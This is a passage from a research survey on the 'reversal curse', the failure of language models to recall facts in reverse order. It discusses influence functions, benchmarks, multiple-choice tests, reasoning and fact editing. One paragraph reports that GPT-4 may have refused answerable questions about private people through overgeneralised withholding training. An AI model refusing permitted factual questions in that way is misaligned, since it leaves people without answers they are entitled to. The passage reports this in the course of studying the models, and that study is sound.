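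influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(z, θ) is the loss on passage z. The vector −∇L is the direction training on the passage would push the weights, and ∇f is the direction that would make the answer more likely. The influence is large when these directions are similar. H describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change, and its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the weights can move without making the model's other predictions much worse.

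In the four-name table W, a passage in the wrong order has no influence because it never changes the cue's row. A large network uses many of the same weights for both directions, so such a passage could have some influence there.

One query was "The first President of the United States was George Washington", with only the name counting as the answer. In the most influential passages, a phrase similar to "first President of the United States" consistently came before Washington's name. In the larger models, this held even when the wording varied considerably.

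That pattern could simply reflect how people write, if most text gives the title before the name. Grosse and colleagues therefore wrote passages in both orders about invented facts, including one about Zorald Pfaff, first President of the Republic of Astrobia. They estimated how much each passage would influence a model to complete the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with Pfaff's name, but didn't train a model on the passages.

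Paraphrases remained influential if they kept the meaning and put Pfaff's name after the rest of the information. Changing the meaning reduced their influence, and removing the name brought it close to zero. Putting the name first also reduced it considerably, but some remained.

The remaining influence had little to do with the fact. When the researchers deleted the part about the presidency from a passage that put the name first, the passage's influence hardly changed. It apparently helped only by making the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely. The researchers found the same result with sentences about an invented substance called gleem, composed of "hydrogenium and oxium".

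Order mattered for translation too. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential passages gave the English text before the Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order of the languages in these passages cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. Their printed example shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. But a passage with only the Mandarin text had an influence of 0.020, so most of the remaining influence came from training the model to produce Mandarin. Subtracting 0.020 from both figures leaves a drop from 0.096 to 0.010, which is close to tenfold.

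This is stronger evidence for the co-occurrence account than a correlation between counts and accuracy, because the researchers changed the order of a passage while keeping its content the same. They also found that influence on typical outputs is spread over many passages, which gives some support to counting passages.

The estimates describe small changes around the final weights, so they could miss larger reorganisations during training. Grosse and colleagues say that models might still learn to generalise across word orders through such reorganisations. The estimates also cover only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network that process each token's representation separately, and leave out the attention layers.

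Grosse and colleagues suggest that order matters because a network starts representing its input in the lower layers but computes the details of its next word in the upper layers. Training on a sentence that begins with "George Washington" therefore changes what the lower layers represent about him. Answering a question with "George Washington" requires that information in the upper layers, which the change in the lower layers does not directly provide.

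This hypothesis fits storage asymmetry more naturally than retrieval asymmetry, since the upper layers would lack the link that the reverse question needs. The influence estimates themselves don't favour either view because they measure only the probability of an answer, as does the likelihood test on invented celebrities.

### What a direct test would have to rule out

Literature searches found no study that counts how often each name in a pair comes first in a pretraining corpus and then tests the model's recall in both directions. He et al. tested both directions but counted names individually, while Liu et al. and Merullo et al. counted pairs without regard to order. Kitouni et al. knew the order of the names in their Wikipedia passages, but not in the rest of Mistral's training text.

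This kind of study is feasible with an open corpus, but it would be observational, and other factors vary along with the order of the names. Zhu and colleagues, who trained small models on invented families, point out that semantic confounds, such as a poorly learned inverse relation, are hard to rule out in models trained on web-scale text. Symmetric relations largely avoid semantic confounds, but they don't remove the others.

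Fame is probably the most serious confound. Famous people appear in more passages in either order, in more varied wording, and alongside more related facts. In the celebrity test, forward questions start from a famous name and reverse questions usually start from an obscure one. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may appear so rarely in GPT-4's training data that the name barely identifies anyone. Tom Cruise's fame should have made his name easier to guess, so it can't explain why GPT-4 failed to produce it. To isolate word order, researchers would need to compare pairs whose names are about equally common but usually appear in different orders.

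Shared surnames could also distort the results. A model that has learned nothing about Karen Lawrence's family might still guess that her child is Jennifer Lawrence, since few people with that surname are as famous. Guessing Karen from Jennifer is much harder. Some of GPT-4's correct reverse answers may therefore have been guesses, which would put its real reverse recall below 33%. Using only pairs with different surnames, such as Pfeiffer and Cruise, would prevent guesses based on surnames.

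Having several right answers to a reverse question matters less for GPT-4, because Berglund and colleagues asked it each question ten times. If a mother had four children and GPT-4 picked one at random each time, it would name the celebrity at least once in 94% of cases. The researchers also report a score of 28% for GPT-4 on these questions, which is probably the average over single attempts. If so, nine more attempts raised the score by only five points. GPT-4 seems to have either known the celebrity or not, with little sign of switching between siblings.

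Siblings could have had a larger effect on the Llama-1 results. The researchers scored these models by the probability they gave to the correct name, and siblings' names would take some of that probability. He et al. avoided the problem by asking models to judge statements instead of supplying names, because "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona" is true however many siblings Diego has.

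Longer names give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it will complete a two-token name 81% of the time and a five-token name only 59% of the time. Scoring only the first token isn't a good solution. Liu and colleagues note that "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" begin with the same token, so they checked the whole answer.

In the celebrity test, length probably made the forward questions harder, because their answers are the parents' names, which are usually rarer, and tokenizers tend to split rare names into more pieces. This effect alone would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. But a long name might also be a worse cue, which would make the reverse questions harder. In the identity-bridge experiments, reverse accuracy was much lower for longer names, but both the cue and the answer were longer, so the results don't separate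 the two effects.

GPT-4 may also have refused questions it could have answered. Berglund and colleagues note that OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals, and that the model might have generalized this training too broadly. The reverse questions were mostly about private people, so they were more likely to be refused.

The prompt may have made this worse by making GPT-4 more likely to answer "I don't know" about obscure people. It told GPT-4 to give that reply when it didn't know an answer, and included three worked examples. The two about Barack Obama and Elon Musk gave a name as the answer, but the third, which asked for the mother of the much less familiar Kathy Pratt, gave "I don't know." Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that slightly different prompts could produce higher accuracy.

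Their tests of Llama-1 largely address both worries. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or withhold information, and the prompt included an example question about Karen Lawrence, answered with the name of her famous daughter. The models were still much better at naming parents than children. Refusals may have widened GPT-4's gap, but they probably did not create it.

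## Tests for facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that fails a reverse question may still store the fact, and another kind of question might elicit it. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to look for such facts. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Whether a question is forward or reverse depends on the order in which the fact's two items appear in the article.

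One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The article names the band first, so the forward question asks for the bassist. The reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.

Two of the ten questions test whether a model has stored the fact. Four test recall, with two wordings in each direction, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of those. Calderon and colleagues asked each of 13 models every question eight times, both with and without thinking (any working a model produces before its answer). A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

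### What counts as stored

To test storage, the researchers gave a model the article's text up to the point just before the second item and had it continue. In a second test, they followed the same text with the forward question. If the model passed either test without thinking, they called the fact "encoded". They said a model "knows" a fact only if it passes all four recall questions.

With thinking turned off, GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts but counted as knowing only 61.8%. For Gemini-3-Pro, the figures were 98.1% and 72.4%. Direction accounts for part of the shortfall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on forward questions and 74% on reverse ones, and 12 of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions.

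A gap of nine points is small compared with the near-total failures on invented facts. The Wikipedia article gives the order in only one document, and other text may well put Paterson before the band. A model trained on both orders could have stored the fact twice, as Coda-Forno and colleagues found in models trained to answer in both directions. The 74% therefore probably includes many facts that the model also read in the order the reverse question uses.

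GPT-5's failures on forward questions are good evidence that models can store facts they don't recall. For 17% of the encoded facts, GPT-5 could complete the article but couldn't answer a forward question, even though both tasks ran in the same direction. The article's text, about 116 words on average, was a better cue than the question. The text may also have made some answers easier to guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that couldn't be guessed.

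The reverse failures are harder to interpret. Both tests of encoding stop just before the second item, so a model that has stored only the forward link can pass them. Storage asymmetry therefore predicts that some facts will count as encoded but fail in reverse. Calderon and colleagues didn't write reverse versions of these tests because the preceding text often contains the answer, frequently as the title of the article.

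The researchers considered whether looking only at encoded facts had favoured the forward questions, which have the same answers as the encoding tests. Reverse recall was still substantially worse when they included every fact. The wider comparison is fairer, but it doesn't show that an encoded fact is available in both directions.

### Multiple choice and forward lookup

Calderon and colleagues' main evidence for retrieval asymmetry comes from multiple-choice questions. With four options, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

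But forward lookup would also let a model answer which band Paterson formed. The model can recall the bassist of each band on the list, using only links from bands to bassists.

Forward lookup could even explain why reverse questions were easier. Suppose a model has an 82.9% chance of recalling the second item from the first, independently for each fact. On a forward multiple-choice question, it recalls the answer 82.9% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, so it answers correctly about 87% of the time.

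On a reverse question, it can try all four options. If it fails to recall anything about the right one, it may still rule out some of the others. With a recall rate of r, its accuracy is

r + (1 − r⁴) / 4,

which is about 96% when r is 0.829. This assumes that the model knows enough about the wrong options to reject them. If it can only confirm a match and never reject one, its accuracy falls back to 87%, the same as for forward questions. A model with no reverse links at all should therefore find reverse multiple choice about as easy as forward multiple choice, or easier. That is what Calderon and colleagues found.

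The wrong options may also have made the reverse questions easier. For the question about Paterson's band, one wrong option was Friends Again, which the question had named as the other musicians' former band. The wrong options in the forward version included James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who were members of Love and Money and so were probably harder to eliminate. This is only one example, but it shows that the two sets of options need not be equally difficult.

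Another possibility is that the model has stored a reverse link that is too weak for recall. Suppose a few passages that name Paterson before the band Love and Money have raised the band's probability as an answer to 1%, while a more famous band has 5% and the three wrong options in a multiple-choice question have 0.1% each. The model would name the famous band when asked an open question but choose correctly from the list. This would fit the co-occurrence account. Multiple choice can't distinguish a weak link from a strong one that the open question fails to retrieve. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can check how often the training text of GPT-5 or Gemini puts the items in each order.

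### Multiple choice after controlled training

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of unknown training text by using the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on text that introduced 30 celebrities name first and 30 description first, then asked open-ended and multiple-choice questions about them. All four options in a multiple-choice question came from the same group of celebrities, so a general preference for names that had served as answers in training couldn't help a model pick the right one.

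The table gives the range of scores across the six models. The scores without options measure how many of the right answer's words appeared in the response. The multiple-choice scores are accuracies, and guessing would give 25%.

| Order in training | Question gives | Without options | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
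| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

In the second row, the models almost never produced the name from the description but usually picked it out of four. This seems to be strong support for retrieval asymmetry, but forward lookup is easy with name-first celebrities, because the model can recall a description from each name on the list. For five of the six models, the reverse multiple-choice version was slightly easier than the forward one, as Calderon and colleagues also found for most of their models.

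For the description-first celebrities, names and descriptions appeared together just as often in training, but the models did no better than chance at recognising the pairs. If training had left an association with no direction, the models should have recognised them. Lin and colleagues make a similar point against the idea that models simply choose options that co-occurred with the description.

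Failure in multiple choice doesn't prove that a fact is missing, as the last row shows, so these results don't establish that only the forward link exists. Without answer options, the models named description-first celebrities well. Their accuracy fell to chance when the question added four names, even though it still supplied the description and the models had the link from description to name.

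Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start recall from names. A model that retrieves facts using each person's name, but not the description, would succeed with celebrities it learned about name-first and retrieve nothing for those it learned about description-first. To test this, they prompted four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. Models without the fine-tuning gave similar results for real celebrities, and attention-based measurements also indicated that names influenced the final choice more than descriptions did.

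For name-first celebrities, writing the fact down raised accuracy in all four models when the question gave the name, to more than 95% in three of them. But it lowered accuracy in all four when the question gave the description, from 65–72% to 33–60%. If the models had recalled the right name from the description, writing it down shouldn't have lowered their accuracy.

Forward lookup may explain this. A model can compare four names without writing anything, but if it has to write a single fact starting with a name, it must choose that name before checking the others. It may then attach the description in the question to the wrong person. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, about a description-first celebrity, a model wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, but the composer was Uriah Hawthorne.

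The pattern was hard to remove. Training for 20 passes instead of three left multiple-choice accuracy near chance for celebrities whose descriptions came before their names in the training text. Adding multiple-choice questions about other celebrities improved accuracy only for those other celebrities. Models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did models trained on invented books and their plots. Using names with about as many tokens as the descriptions made little difference, so the shortness of names is probably not the cause.

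Lin and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from pretraining. They sampled 16,400 English Wikipedia articles, extracted about 100,000 sentences containing people's names, and had a language model judge the grammar. A person's name was the subject of 76.9% of the valid sentences. The researchers checked 500 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 94.4%. If they are right about the cause, the order of the pretraining text affects both which links a model stores and which item it starts from when it searches for an answer.

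The psychologists' rule that people can recognize what they fail to recall doesn't carry over neatly to language models. When Lin and colleagues trained two of the models by blank infilling, the models scored 92% and 88% at producing name-first celebrities' names from their descriptions, but only 55% and 52% at picking the same names from four options.

### Scoring a name before the model sees it

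Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test blocks forward lookup, in which the model recalls a description from a name. The prompt contains only the description, so the model has to assign a probability to "Daphne" before any candidate's name has appeared. Once "Daphne" is in place, the model could in principle use it to predict "Barrington", so the strictest version of the test would score only the first token of each name.

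In the likelihood test, models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, while Lin and colleagues' models chose the right name about 70% of the time in multiple choice. Both results would make sense if training on name-first sentences created a link from the name to the description but not the reverse. Models could use that link in multiple choice, where the names are in the prompt, but not in the likelihood test, where they aren't.

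Retrieval asymmetry and the storage view predict the same results on both tests. If retrieval is asymmetric, the fact could be stored in a neutral form, with the name as the better cue, but reaching the description from the name is what the storage view means by a forward link. The comparison also involves different models, since Berglund and colleagues used GPT-3 and Lin and colleagues used smaller chat models.

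A partial cue might distinguish a fact that is missing from one that is stored but not recalled. Suppose the training set contains ten directors whose first names begin with D, all mentioned equally often. Researchers could give the model the description of Barrington's film, state that the director's first name begins with D, and measure the probability of each of the ten names. On the storage view, the hint should raise all ten about equally. If the fact is stored but the description is too weak a cue, the hint might make Daphne the most probable name. A model answering immediately would have little opportunity to try the ten names one at a time, though researchers would still need to rule out that it did so internally.

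### What thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking nearly closed the gap between the two directions for GPT-5. It raised the model's recall of encoded facts by about 12 points on forward questions and 19 points on reverse ones, which reduced the gap from nine points to two. Thinking narrowed the gap for nine of the 13 models, but not for most of the Gemma3 models, which weren't specially trained to think and were only instructed to reason step by step.

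On the simplest storage view, extra thinking time shouldn't help if the reverse link doesn't exist. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the gain from thinking: more varied answers, inference from other facts, and easier access to the fact itself. In the models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, so more varied answers can't be the main reason for the gain.

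Two observations suggest that thinking makes stored facts easier to access rather than helping models infer them. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but could not recall without it, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Each question also involves only one fact, so answering it doesn't require a chain of reasoning.

Neither reason works well for reverse questions. The two views disagree about whether a reverse question takes one step. If no link leads from the Boardwalk club to Oasis, the model needs several steps. It might recall that the club was in Manchester, think of bands from Manchester, and then recall where each of them first played. The last step needs the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which the encoding test measures. So if thinking works by generating candidates and checking them in the forward direction, it should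 also recover far more encoded facts than unencoded ones.

There is independent evidence that generating related facts helps recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning enabled models to answer simple factual questions that they effectively could not answer without it. In a summary of that work, also titled *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) attribute this to two mechanisms. A model can use the extra tokens for computation that doesn't appear in their content, and it can write down related facts that make the answer easier to recall.

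Invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter, not just its length. This fits retrieval asymmetry, in which a related fact is a better cue. It also fits a search for candidates, since thinking about Manchester could bring up Oasis through links that the model learned in the usual direction. To choose between these explanations for reverse questions, one could test whether the right name appears only after facts that lead to it or also after filler text of the same length. Only the second result would be hard to explain as a written search.

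Failing a question with thinking enabled doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored the fact, either. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concludes that models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. GPT-5 might therefore answer some of the reverse questions it still failed if it were better at searching its memory.

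The gaps may also have changed in size. Calderon and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that frontier models store nearly all the facts but struggle to recall many of them. The newest models they tested were Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2.

### Stored facts that depend on the prompt

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows most clearly that a model can learn a fact and fail to produce it. Jang, Kim and Lee trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw these facts only as statements ("The capital of X is Y"). The other also saw them in four more forms, such as questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, which appeared only as statements.

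The researchers tested the new facts with several prompts, three of which appear below. Neither copy was trained on the list or colon prompt.

| Prompt | Trained earlier on statements only | Trained earlier on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |

The copy trained only on statements still had zero accuracy on the list prompt after four times as much training on the new facts. Changing the end of that prompt from a colon to "is" raised its accuracy to 94.8%, so the copy had learned the new capitals but did not produce them after a colon.

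Jang and colleagues also replaced the network's internal state just before the answer, swapping the state from the list prompt for one from the statement prompt. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. A state from a prompt about a different country worked nearly as well, at 95.1%. That state couldn't have supplied the right capital, so the capital must already have been in the weights.

The researchers also ranked the right capital against all 2,000 candidates by the probability the model gave each one's first token, and the gap between the statement and list prompts grew close to its maximum. A low probability after one prompt can therefore coexist with a stored fact, which weakens one inference from the likelihood test. Coming first is harder than beating one random name, however, so a capital that failed to come first could still have been more likely than most of the others.

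Every prompt gives the country and the model must supply the capital, so the experiment doesn't test reverse recall. The remedy is still informative because it worked even when the practice used unrelated facts. After earlier training on currencies, accuracy on the list and colon prompts averaged 94%. After training in which every country had the wrong capital, it was 68%. Writing just 1% of the new facts (about ten) in the five forms raised accuracy on the colon prompt for other facts from 2.4% to 50.8%.

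By contrast, training on reverse questions about 50,000 people didn't help Allen-Zhu and Li's models answer such questions about anyone else. Unfamiliarity with the type of prompt is therefore a much better explanation for the failures that Jang and colleagues found than for the reversal curse.

Jang and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with those of Calderon and colleagues, who ran 104 comparisons between article-like and conversational wordings and found no significant difference. The likely reason is that large commercial models were trained on questions in many forms. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small but more recent than Pythia, scored 60% on the list prompt without the extra forms. If so, direction still affects recall in large models, but wording mostly no longer does.

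Where a model is in a memorised text can also determine what it can recall. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training GPT-2 Large to memorise Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a label such as its title. (This Zhu group is different from the two behind the proofs and the family-relationship experiments.) Given the title, the model recited 85% of the test paragraphs exactly. When asked for a particular sentence, it was right only 34.5% of the time, mostly when that sentence came first. With the paragraph in the prompt, it was right 97% of the time.

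The model had stored the sentences it failed to recall, since it scored 98.5% when it recited the whole paragraph before giving the sentence. Shuffling the sentences during training also raised the score, to 97%. When the model was given the right title, recitation raised its accuracy on questions about the content from 26.7% to 59.7%, but with a random wrong title, recitation lowered accuracy from 20.7% to 16.0%.

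Starting from the beginning of a text and reading forward restored recall in these experiments, but a reverse question prevents this. The article about Paterson's band begins with "Love and Money", which is the answer to the reverse question, so a model would need the answer before it could start reciting the article. Thinking may help when it leads the model to another starting point, such as an article on Friends Again that mentions what its members did next.

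### Why yes-or-no judgements depend on order

In a study by He and colleagues, models accepted many true statements in one order and rejected them in the other, with a gap of up to 26 percentage points. Both names were in the prompt, as they are in multiple choice, yet Calderon and colleagues found no disadvantage for reverse questions in multiple choice. The studies differ in question format, the fame of the names and the models tested.

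Differences between the models are the least likely explanation for the contrast. The largest OLMo 2 model in He and colleagues' study has 32 billion parameters, only slightly more than the 27 billion in the largest Gemma3 model that Calderon and colleagues tested. In all 13 of Calderon and colleagues' models, direction mattered much less in multiple choice than in recall. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the contrast, though different training could still play a part.

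The test format probably matters a good deal. In multiple choice, the model has to pick an option, so a slight preference for the right answer is enough. In a yes-or-no judgement, that preference may not overcome a general tendency to answer "no" when a sentence starts with an unfamiliar name. In multiple choice, this tendency applies equally to all four options, so it cancels out.

The yes-or-no results also suggest that models don't always use forward lookup when they could. Asked whether Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego, a model could start from Diego, recall Raul, and say yes. If models did this reliably, the order of the names would hardly matter. Multiple choice may encourage forward lookup because it presents several candidates to compare.

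Fame could also account for the difference. He et al. deliberately paired frequent names with rarer ones. In WikiProfile, the first item is often the article's title, but the second may be a city, a date or another person, and either could be more common. If the more famous item came first about as often as it came second, fame could have a large effect on individual facts that cancels out in the average.

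Fame affected recall in WikiProfile. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group, compared with 84.6% in the second. However, page visits measure an article's popularity, not how often each of the two names appears in the training text.

Testing one model on the same facts in both formats would help separate these explanations. OLMo 2 would be a good choice because its training text is open, so researchers could match the names for frequency and count how often each comes first. The test would also need false statements, to measure the model's tendency to answer "no", and wrong options about which the model has learned no facts, to make forward lookup less useful. If the model did worse on reverse questions when it could no longer rule out the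 wrong options, much of its earlier success in multiple choice must have come from forward links.

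## Measurements inside the network

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers whether it lacks a link from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise or has one it can't use. But they can look for the link directly in the model's weights and in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

It would be evidence for retrieval asymmetry if changing one stored fact changed the answers in both directions, or if Cruise's name were detectable in the network's processing of "Pfeiffer" even though the model doesn't produce it. Storage asymmetry predicts that changing the forward link doesn't change the reverse answer, and that a model that answers in both directions has two separate links.

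### Keys, values and one-way edits

Each layer of a transformer combines attention with a feed-forward part, which is another name for the multilayer perceptron. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets the feed-forward part as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V,

where x is a vector representing the text so far and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of K is a key, and when x matches a key, the layer outputs the corresponding row of V, its value. On this picture, Cruise's vector can match a key whose value points to Pfeiffer. Pfeiffer's vector doesn't match that key, and nothing leads from a value back to its key. *DiffER* gives this as the mechanism behind the reversal curse, but points out that such explanations rely almost entirely on autoregressive models.

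*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used the same picture to change single facts. Its method, ROME, takes the key k that the network computes at the last token of the subject and changes a weight matrix W so that k brings out a new value z:

W ← W + (z − Wk)k̂ᵀ.

Here k̂ is an adjusted version of k for which k̂ᵀk = 1. A query with a different key q receives only a fraction k̂ᵀq of the change, which is close to zero if the two keys have little in common. ROME's edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about Seattle's iconic landmark did not change its answers about the Space Needle, so changing both took two edits. The post *But is it really in Rome?* lists this among the method's limitations.

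If a single record served both directions, the edit should have changed both answers, so the result seems to favour storage asymmetry. But ROME writes its change at the subject's key, and a reverse question doesn't mention the subject. If Seattle's key led to a shared record deeper in the network, the edit could have redirected the key and left the record unchanged. The post also notes that edits work better when they cover several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, so a successful edit at one layer doesn't mean that the whole fact was stored there.

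*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J answer forward questions. The early feed-forward layers first add information to the vector at the subject's last token. When the researchers converted this vector into words, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". Information about the relation then reaches the final token, and attention in the upper layers extracts the right attribute from the subject's vector.

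This method could provide direct evidence for retrieval asymmetry. If "Cruise" ranked high in the vector for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in a model that couldn't name her son, the model would have reached the fact and then failed to use it. However, Geva and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't show what happens when recall fails.

### Edits to diffusion models

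ROME's one-way edits might result from the left-to-right design of GPT models, in which the subject's vector can't contain information from later words. Guo and colleagues therefore studied LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two masked diffusion models that use context from both directions.

To locate the lookup, the researchers first hid the subject, which made the model lose the answer, and then restored parts of the model's internal state. In LLaDA, restoring the first layer's attention and the next eight feed-forward layers at the subject's position recovered 94% of the answer's lost probability. When the researchers instead hid the subject and asked the model to supply it, the object's position played the same role. Unlike the GPT models, these models can form a key on either name.

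The next test measured whether an edit made in one direction also works in the other. Suppose an edit makes Paris the capital of England. The reverse question is which country has Paris as its capital, and the answer counts as correct if the model assigns England a higher probability than France. A yes-or-no question is whether England's capital is Paris. The table gives success rates on BAKE, a benchmark of such edits.

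| Model | Edit | Edited statement | Reverse question | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | None | – | 22.4% | 30.6% |
| LLaDA-8B | Forward only | 95.5% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | Forward and reverse | 97.0% | 42.0% | 41.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | Both, from varied masked versions | 98.5% | 63.2% | 55.6% |
| Dream-7B | None | – | 20.3% | 18.2% |
| Dream-7B | Forward only | 94.9% | 20.1% | 32.1% |
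| Dream-7B | Forward and reverse | 94.1% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Dream-7B | Both, from varied masked versions | 97.7% | 83.6% | 55.8% |

The forward edit almost always worked, but it did not change the score on the reverse question. That score rose only after Guo and colleagues added a second association with its key on "Paris". For LLaDA, they also measured k̂ᵀq, the fraction of the edit that each kind of question activated. With only a forward key, this fraction averaged 0.08 for reverse questions and about 0.61 for paraphrases. Adding a reverse key raised the reverse-question average to 0.56.

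Guo and colleagues distinguish whether a network can represent the reverse answer from whether an edit is reachable from the reverse question. Their remedy was to write another entry, the kind that is missing on the storage view, although reachability sounds like the retrieval view. The result favours storage asymmetry for edited facts, though somewhat weakly, because the old link from Paris to France remained and a small gain for England might not have been enough to overtake it. The method also changes a few chosen weights, whereas ordinary training can change all of them.

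The result is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' finding that masked training on forward sentences improves reverse recall. Masked training sometimes makes the model predict the first name from the second, whereas the forward-only edit always keeps the subject visible.

Forward-only edits raised the yes-or-no scores by 8 points for LLaDA and 14 for Dream. A question that asks whether England's capital is Paris contains "England", so it can activate the forward key. A model can therefore get better at recognising a fact without getting better at reverse recall. Forward lookup would explain success on multiple-choice questions in the same way. Some of the gain could instead come from the models answering yes more often. Guo and colleagues warn that models already say yes to many such questions before any edit.

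### Two entries where reversal succeeds

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that had learned to answer in reverse through training, rather than by having facts edited into them afterward. They wanted to see whether the models used one record of a fact for both directions or a separate record for each.

They used four sets of invented facts. The simplest links 1,000 entities through 20 relations, and each fact is three tokens long. The second contains nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The third is the celebrity dataset of Berglund and colleagues, and the last is a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names. For each set, the training text included many facts in both orders, but the test facts only in the forward order.

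The researchers compared three training methods. With next-token prediction, accuracy on the reverse questions stayed near zero. The second method, masked language modelling, trains the model to fill in hidden words. The third adapts this idea to models that read left to right. Each training example is a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence, which the model learns to predict. The model can use the film title in the first copy to predict "Daphne Barrington" at the start of the second.

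| Test facts | Masked language modelling | Masked copy before full text | Either method, first item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because on all but the three-token facts, masked language modelling used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the other method used Gemma-3 (4 billion).

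In the last column, the models still received both items in every sentence, but training never hid the first one. Reverse accuracy fell to zero, so the models could recall the first item only if they had been trained to predict it. With the three-token facts, this training was nearly sufficient for the left-to-right model. Masked language modelling worked reliably only when training sometimes hid the second item too.

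Forward recall also requires training the model to predict the item. In another experiment, the researchers trained a masked model without ever hiding the second item, and it scored 0% when asked to supply that item. It had used the second item as context throughout training but had not learned to produce it. This supports counting the predictions a model has to make during training, not just the sentences in which two names appear.

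The models that succeeded in reverse had learned which relation held in which direction, not just a loose association between the two names. When given "glon are more dangerous than", which reverses the claim in training, they never answered "femp".

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations in the feed-forward layers at the point where the model supplies its answer. Averaged over 20 facts, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. With masked language modelling, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact. This fits separate entries for the two directions better than a single representation that ignores direction.

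A model could represent a fact and its reverse very differently but still relate them in a regular way, for example by making the same change to every forward fact to get its reverse. To look for such a pattern, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reverse fact from those for its forward version. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish this difference from the difference between two separate facts. The probe couldn't distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact in the left-to-right model, and in the masked language model it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same first item.

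The distances suggest that the left-to-right model groups facts by their first item more strongly than the masked language model does, but the probe suggests the opposite. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe could miss a nonlinear rule for reversing facts. The measurements are consistent with two entries per fact, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments that changed what the models had to predict.

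### One structure that works both ways

Some small models do seem to learn a structure that works in both directions. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half the families, the training text left out who each person's father and mother were but still named each parent's sons and daughters.

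All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but those trained with little weight decay failed to supply the missing parents. With more weight decay, some models reached near-perfect accuracy, while others trained the same way from different random starting points still failed.

The researchers compared one successful model with one that had failed. They tested whether a single matrix M could represent a relation through the score

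score(s, o) = sᵀMo,

where s and o are the model's internal vectors for two people. The score should be high when o is, for example, the husband of s. Starting from s, the vector Mᵀs points to the husband, and starting from o, the vector Mo points back to his wife. The same matrix therefore serves both directions.

In the middle layers of the successful model, such matrices identified the right person in other families more than 95% of the time. The husband matrix, reversed in this way, also identified wives accurately. In the failed model, the probes' accuracy stayed near one third, as expected from picking at random among the three people in a family who fit the relation.

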